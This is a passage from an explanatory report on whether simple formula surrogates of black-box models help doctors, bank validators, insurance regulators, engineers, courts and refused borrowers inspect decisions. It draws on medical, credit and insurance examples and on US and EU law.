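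Testing could start with simulated readers, which would cost less than human ones. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) gives a language model the text of a fitted model and grades its answers to questions such as what the fitted model would output for a given input. Chen and colleagues trained programs on the same information that their workers saw. The explanations that were most useful to the programs were broadly the same ones that were most useful to the workers, but the programs were far more accurate and detected the age defect every time when given the additive curves. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can answer without using the explanation, so a good score may not mean that the explanation helped.

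A test with people would need a control group of auditors who can query the system but don't see the formula. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan a similar control in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, but for a different task, in which a language model repairs faulty game-playing and control software with or without explanations. They haven't reported results yet. A test of formulas should include some faults that the formula omits, since these are the most likely to mislead its readers, and some models without faults.

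The test would also have to be fairly large. If auditors caught 50% of the faults without the formula and 70% with it, researchers would need about 90 independent audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

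## Where inspection matters: medicine, lending, insurance and the law

Without a trial of formulas on human auditors, the case for using a formula depends on what the inspector needs. A cancer specialist may want an equation that a clinic can use. Someone refused a loan wants to know the reason for that decision, and a formula that suits the specialist can mislead them.

### Equations for cancer patients

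Doctors and guideline committees inspect a risk model before anyone uses it on patients. Alaa and van der Schaar cite the American Joint Committee on Cancer's 2016 criteria for accepting risk models. They read these criteria as requiring "transparent equations", and say a symbolic metamodel lets a machine-learning model comply because the metamodel fits on a piece of paper.

A surrogate formula lets doctors inspect how a patient's risk is calculated only if they use the formula itself. If the hospital keeps running the original model, patients' risk estimates still come from a model that nobody has written down as an equation. If doctors switch to the formula, it becomes the risk model, and they need to know how well it predicts deaths.

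The example in the 2019 paper uses the records of 2,000 breast cancer patients from the UK cancer registry. Alaa and van der Schaar trained an XGBoost model that uses age, tumour size, tumour grade, number of lymph nodes and oestrogen-receptor status to predict death within five years. They compared it with PREDICT, an online calculator that they describe as the most commonly used risk equation. They measured each model's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. XGBoost scored 0.833 and PREDICT 0.762.

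They then fitted a formula to XGBoost and wrote that it lets clinicians use the accurate model without worrying about its black-box nature. But the main text doesn't print the formula or give its AUC or its agreement with XGBoost, so a doctor can't tell how much of XGBoost's lead the formula keeps. The method also fits formulas to evenly spread inputs. If the number of lymph nodes ran from 0 to 40, three quarters of the queries would have more than 10, which is true of few real patients.

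Alaa and van der Schaar also fitted a formula to PREDICT, although it is already an equation, and compared how the two formulas rank the inputs. They concluded that PREDICT gives some inputs too much importance and others too little, which may be why XGBoost does better. But XGBoost also had the advantage of training on patients from the same dataset. The chart of rankings also includes HER2 status (another tumour marker) and whether screening found the tumour. Neither is among the five inputs listed, so it isn't clear what a doctor would have to enter.

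### What a formula can cost in accuracy

*Global and Local Interpretation of black-box Machine Learning models* (Jana, Minacapelli and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for the formula itself, but for another disease. It applied the same method to three models of severe COVID-19, defined as death, intensive care or mechanical ventilation. The models used 20 inputs, mostly laboratory results. The team trained them on 274 patients and tested them on 118.

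| Black box | Its AUC | AUC of the formula | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.829 | 0.790 | 0.039 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.833 | 0.763 | 0.070 |
| XGBoost | 0.820 | 0.752 | 0.068 |

XGBoost's lead over PREDICT in the breast cancer example was 0.071, so a loss like the last two would cancel nearly all of it. The breast cancer formula may well have lost less, since it had fewer inputs and was based on more patients. The COVID-19 losses are also uncertain because only 36 of the test patients had a severe outcome, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.045.

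These formulas wouldn't fit comfortably on a piece of paper either. With 20 inputs, the method has 210 functions to fit. The paper prints a few terms of each formula and leaves the rest to a code repository. The formula for the random forest has the form

risk = 1 / (5.63 · e^E),

where E is a long sum. Nothing in this form keeps the risk below 100%, and it goes above that whenever E is less than −1.73. AUC can't reveal the problem because it depends only on the order of the patients. A doctor who quotes a percentage to a patient needs a calibration check too: of the patients given a risk of about 10%, about 10% should have had the outcome.

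Jana and colleagues also found that all three formulas gave weight to bilirubin and D-dimer, two blood measurements that neither the black boxes' own rankings nor two other explanation methods had picked out. Medical knowledge supports both, and the team concluded that the finding made the black boxes more trustworthy. It could equally be a sign that the formulas misdescribe the models.

The ranking is also doubtful because the team based it on the coefficients of single inputs. In the random forest's formula, the largest of these is 0.009, while the largest coefficient on a product of two inputs is 3.81, over 400 times as big. Which inputs matter may well depend on the products.

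A hospital that wants an equation should therefore compare the surrogate, on new patients, with an equation fitted directly to patient outcomes. If the direct equation predicts as well, the hospital doesn't need the black box or the surrogate. If the hospital keeps the black box, a formula might still help its staff look for faults, though the stroke-model audit didn't establish whether it would.

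### Bank validators and examiners

In a US bank, validators check a credit model that their colleagues have built or bought, and government examiners check how the bank manages its models. The main guidance for this work used to be a 2011 document known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists three other documents the agencies withdrew at the same time, including a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

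The new guidance, SR 26-2, sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies won't criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI. In April, the agencies were planning a request for information on banks' use of AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that bankers have to work out many AI questions for themselves.

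This guidance doesn't require a bank to show anyone a formula, but a validator may find one useful for checking conceptual soundness, one of the two kinds of check the OCC describes. In this check, the validator judges whether a model's design and logic make sense. A formula that shows risk falling as debt rises, for example, gives the validator something specific to question. The other check, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what borrowers did, and for that the validator has to use the model itself.

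The guidance also covers validating vendor products. A formula is probably most useful there, since the bank may be able to run applicants through a purchased scoring model without seeing how it works.

If the bank starts making decisions with the formula, it has to consider whether the formula is a model that needs validating. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, but covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical theory. A five-node formula looks like arithmetic, but a careful bank would validate it because a statistical search produced it.

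### Reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants refused credit by a US lender to the specific reasons. Telling applicants only that they missed the qualifying score isn't specific enough under Regulation B, which implements the act. Under the regulation's official commentary, the lender should give the factors it actually considered or scored. A reason taken from a surrogate may not be one of those factors.

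The lender in the earlier example uses the risk score 0.5a + 0.5b, where a is missed payments and b is the share of the credit limit in use, both rescaled to average 0. The surrogate 0.95 · a had an R² of 0.95. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a score above 0.8, and an applicant has a = 1.0 and b = 1.8.

| Applicant's record | Lender's model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 1.40, refuse | 0.95, refuse |
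| Missed payments at the average | 0.90, refuse | 0, approve |
| Credit use at the average | 0.50, approve | 0.95, refuse |

The model and the surrogate both produce a refusal, but the surrogate can attribute it only to missed payments. An applicant who acted on that explanation could spend years building a clean record and be refused again, when paying down a credit card would have been enough. If both inputs follow bell curves with the correlation of 0.9 used before, about 4% of applicants have credit use at least this far above their missed payments.

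A surrogate gives no reason for some refusals because it would have approved those applicants, as in the hidden penalty example.

A lender can avoid these risks by running its own model on the applicant's file with one input changed. It still has to choose which changes to try, and if no single change would lead to an approval, it has to try combinations.

An examiner could also use the surrogate to decide which refusal letters to read. If the formula depends heavily on credit use while most of the letters give missed payments as the reason, the examiner has a reason to rerun some of those applicants' files through the lender's model. This check doesn't require the formula to be right about any particular applicant.

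### Surrogates that set insurance prices

Insurance regulators inspect prices, which many insurers already set with something close to a short formula. A typical car tariff multiplies a base price by one factor per input. If the base price is €300 and the factors are 1.5 for drivers under 25 and 1.2 for powerful cars, a driver under 25 with a powerful car pays €540. The insurer can print the factors as a rating table.

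In the Society of Actuaries article on car insurance, the surrogate regression could itself serve as the tariff. A regulator might then approve the regression even if they would hesitate over the complex model behind it.

Converting the complex model into a table of factors may lose some of its behaviour. Suppose the model predicts that young drivers of powerful cars cost three times the base price. A table with one factor for age and one for the car can't reproduce that without distorting other prices, unless someone adds a factor for the combination.

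Once the table sets the prices, the regulator can read the whole pricing model, but the insurer still needs a reason to prefer the table to an ordinary regression fitted to claims. The article's test on French third-party motor policies doesn't provide a strong one. XGBoost and the ordinary regression had similar root mean squared errors, and XGBoost did better only on mean absolute error. According to the article, XGBoost's usual advantage didn't appear in this example.

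Mean absolute error is also a poor measure for insurance, because most customers never claim. Suppose 5% of policies have a claim of €2,000 and the rest have none, so the average cost is €100 per policy. Charging everyone €100 gives a mean absolute error of €190, while charging nothing gives €100, so this measure favours a price of zero. Root mean squared error ranks the two prices correctly, but narrowly, with €436 for charging €100 and €447 for charging nothing.

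Total premium income matters too. An actuary can set up a regression on claims so that its prices add up to the total claims in the data, but a surrogate's prices will add up to roughly the complex model's total. If that total is 5% too low, the surrogate's total will be about 5% too low as well.

Discrimination is a subtler risk. The article suggests further research on whether a surrogate can "hide" predictor variables, and a simple example shows that it can. Suppose the complex model predicts a cost of €120 for men and €100 for women, whatever they drive, in a place where the law forbids pricing by gender. The insurer leaves gender out of the surrogate but includes the model of car. If men are 80% of the drivers of one car and 20% of the drivers of another, the best-fitting surrogate prices for the two cars are €116 and €104. A woman with the first car then pays 12% more than a woman with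 the second, only because the complex model used gender.

A regression fitted to claims without gender would show the same pattern if men really did cost more. A surrogate can show it even if they don't, because its table copies the complex model's mistakes. A regulator should therefore ask for the original model's inputs as well as the final table, and compare the table's factors with those from a regression on claims.

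### Engineers and their simulators

In engineering, surrogates are usually emulators, and the engineer who commissioned an emulator is usually the one who inspects it. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that an emulator can make a simulation harder to understand, because it adds another layer of approximation between the design and the physics.

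One suggested remedy is to apply explanation methods to the emulator, first to find which inputs matter across the whole design space and then to examine critical points such as failures. With only a few design variables, a formula could be both the emulator and the explanation. The engineer can check an odd term by running the simulator again at that point. Common explanation methods often work poorly when inputs are strongly correlated or the system changes over time, and a formula fitted to the same data would probably have similar problems.

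### A credit score before the EU's highest court

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

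A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the case as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

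The judges held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm has to explain the calculation even if it is complex.

So even the true formula isn't a sufficient explanation by itself if it is complex. A short surrogate avoids that objection but conflicts with the words "actually applied", since the firm applied the original model. A firm could perhaps satisfy the judges with a short formula and a plain account of it, if that formula itself produced the score.

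CK's case shows how a simple description can mislead. According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, although the actual assessment had found the opposite. The judges said that her right would cover an explanation of that difference. If a surrogate approved someone whom the model refused, that difference would need explaining too.

The judgment also allows the Austrian court to find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a better kind of explanation because the firm can work it out by rerunning its model with altered data, as in the loan example, whereas a surrogate would only estimate it.

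*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that a firm claiming a trade secret must still give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule that denies access to trade secrets. An authority might fit a surrogate to help its staff understand the model, but it shouldn't accept the firm's surrogate in place of the information it is entitled to.

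The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. They were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which also covers cases where a human makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, doesn't already provide it.

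A formula can explain at most part of a decision that also involves human judgement. If a loan officer looked at a score, a payslip and a letter from an employer, a formula for the score doesn't explain how the officer weighed the three. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, explaining the officer's judgement matters as much as explaining the score.

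An amendment known as the AI Omnibus changed the dates when it took effect in July 2026. The dates below come from the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act (unchanged) |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
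| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Annex III includes credit assessment, and Annex I covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027. The amendment didn't postpone the article, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027.

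If a high-risk system is already in use when the Act's high-risk rules start, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is public authorities, which have a 2030 deadline. A bank that never redesigned its 2026 credit model might therefore stay outside these rules indefinitely. The GDPR right has no such delay, so it is the one to use now for a fully automated refusal.

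### Where a formula is enough

The table sorts these settings by the most that a formula surrogate can do in each. The last column is a judgement.

| Inspector | What they need | Role of a formula surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors choosing a risk equation | Accuracy and calibration on new patients | Can replace the model |
| Insurance regulator | The tariff, and how the insurer derived it | Can replace the model |
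| Engineer | Speed, accuracy and a view of what drives the result | Can replace the simulator for routine runs |
| Bank validator or examiner | Evidence that the model's logic is sound and its predictions hold | Can suggest what to test |
| Data protection authority or court | The procedure the firm applied, including any trade secrets | Can help staff understand the model |
| Refused borrower | The reasons for one decision | Not enough |

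In the first two rows, the formula could realistically replace the black box because it can make the predictions itself, and these can eventually be checked against deaths and claims. Lenders could also replace the black box and check the formula against repayments, although the financial scorecards discussed earlier lost much of their accuracy when nobody tuned the cut-offs. In all these cases, a formula could instead be fitted directly to outcomes, so using a black box to derive one is worthwhile only if the resulting formula is better.

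When a validator or an authority examines the formula, the original model stays in use, so a finding counts only after they confirm it by querying that model. A wrong term in the formula then wastes some of the examiner's time but doesn't harm a customer.

A refused borrower, or a defendant with a COMPAS score, is in a weaker position because they usually can't run the query. The organisation has to run it on their file and explain the result in plain words, such as "we would have approved you if you had been using less than half of your credit limit". The borrower or defendant also needs to see the data behind the decision, since the cause may be another person's debt entered in their file by mistake.
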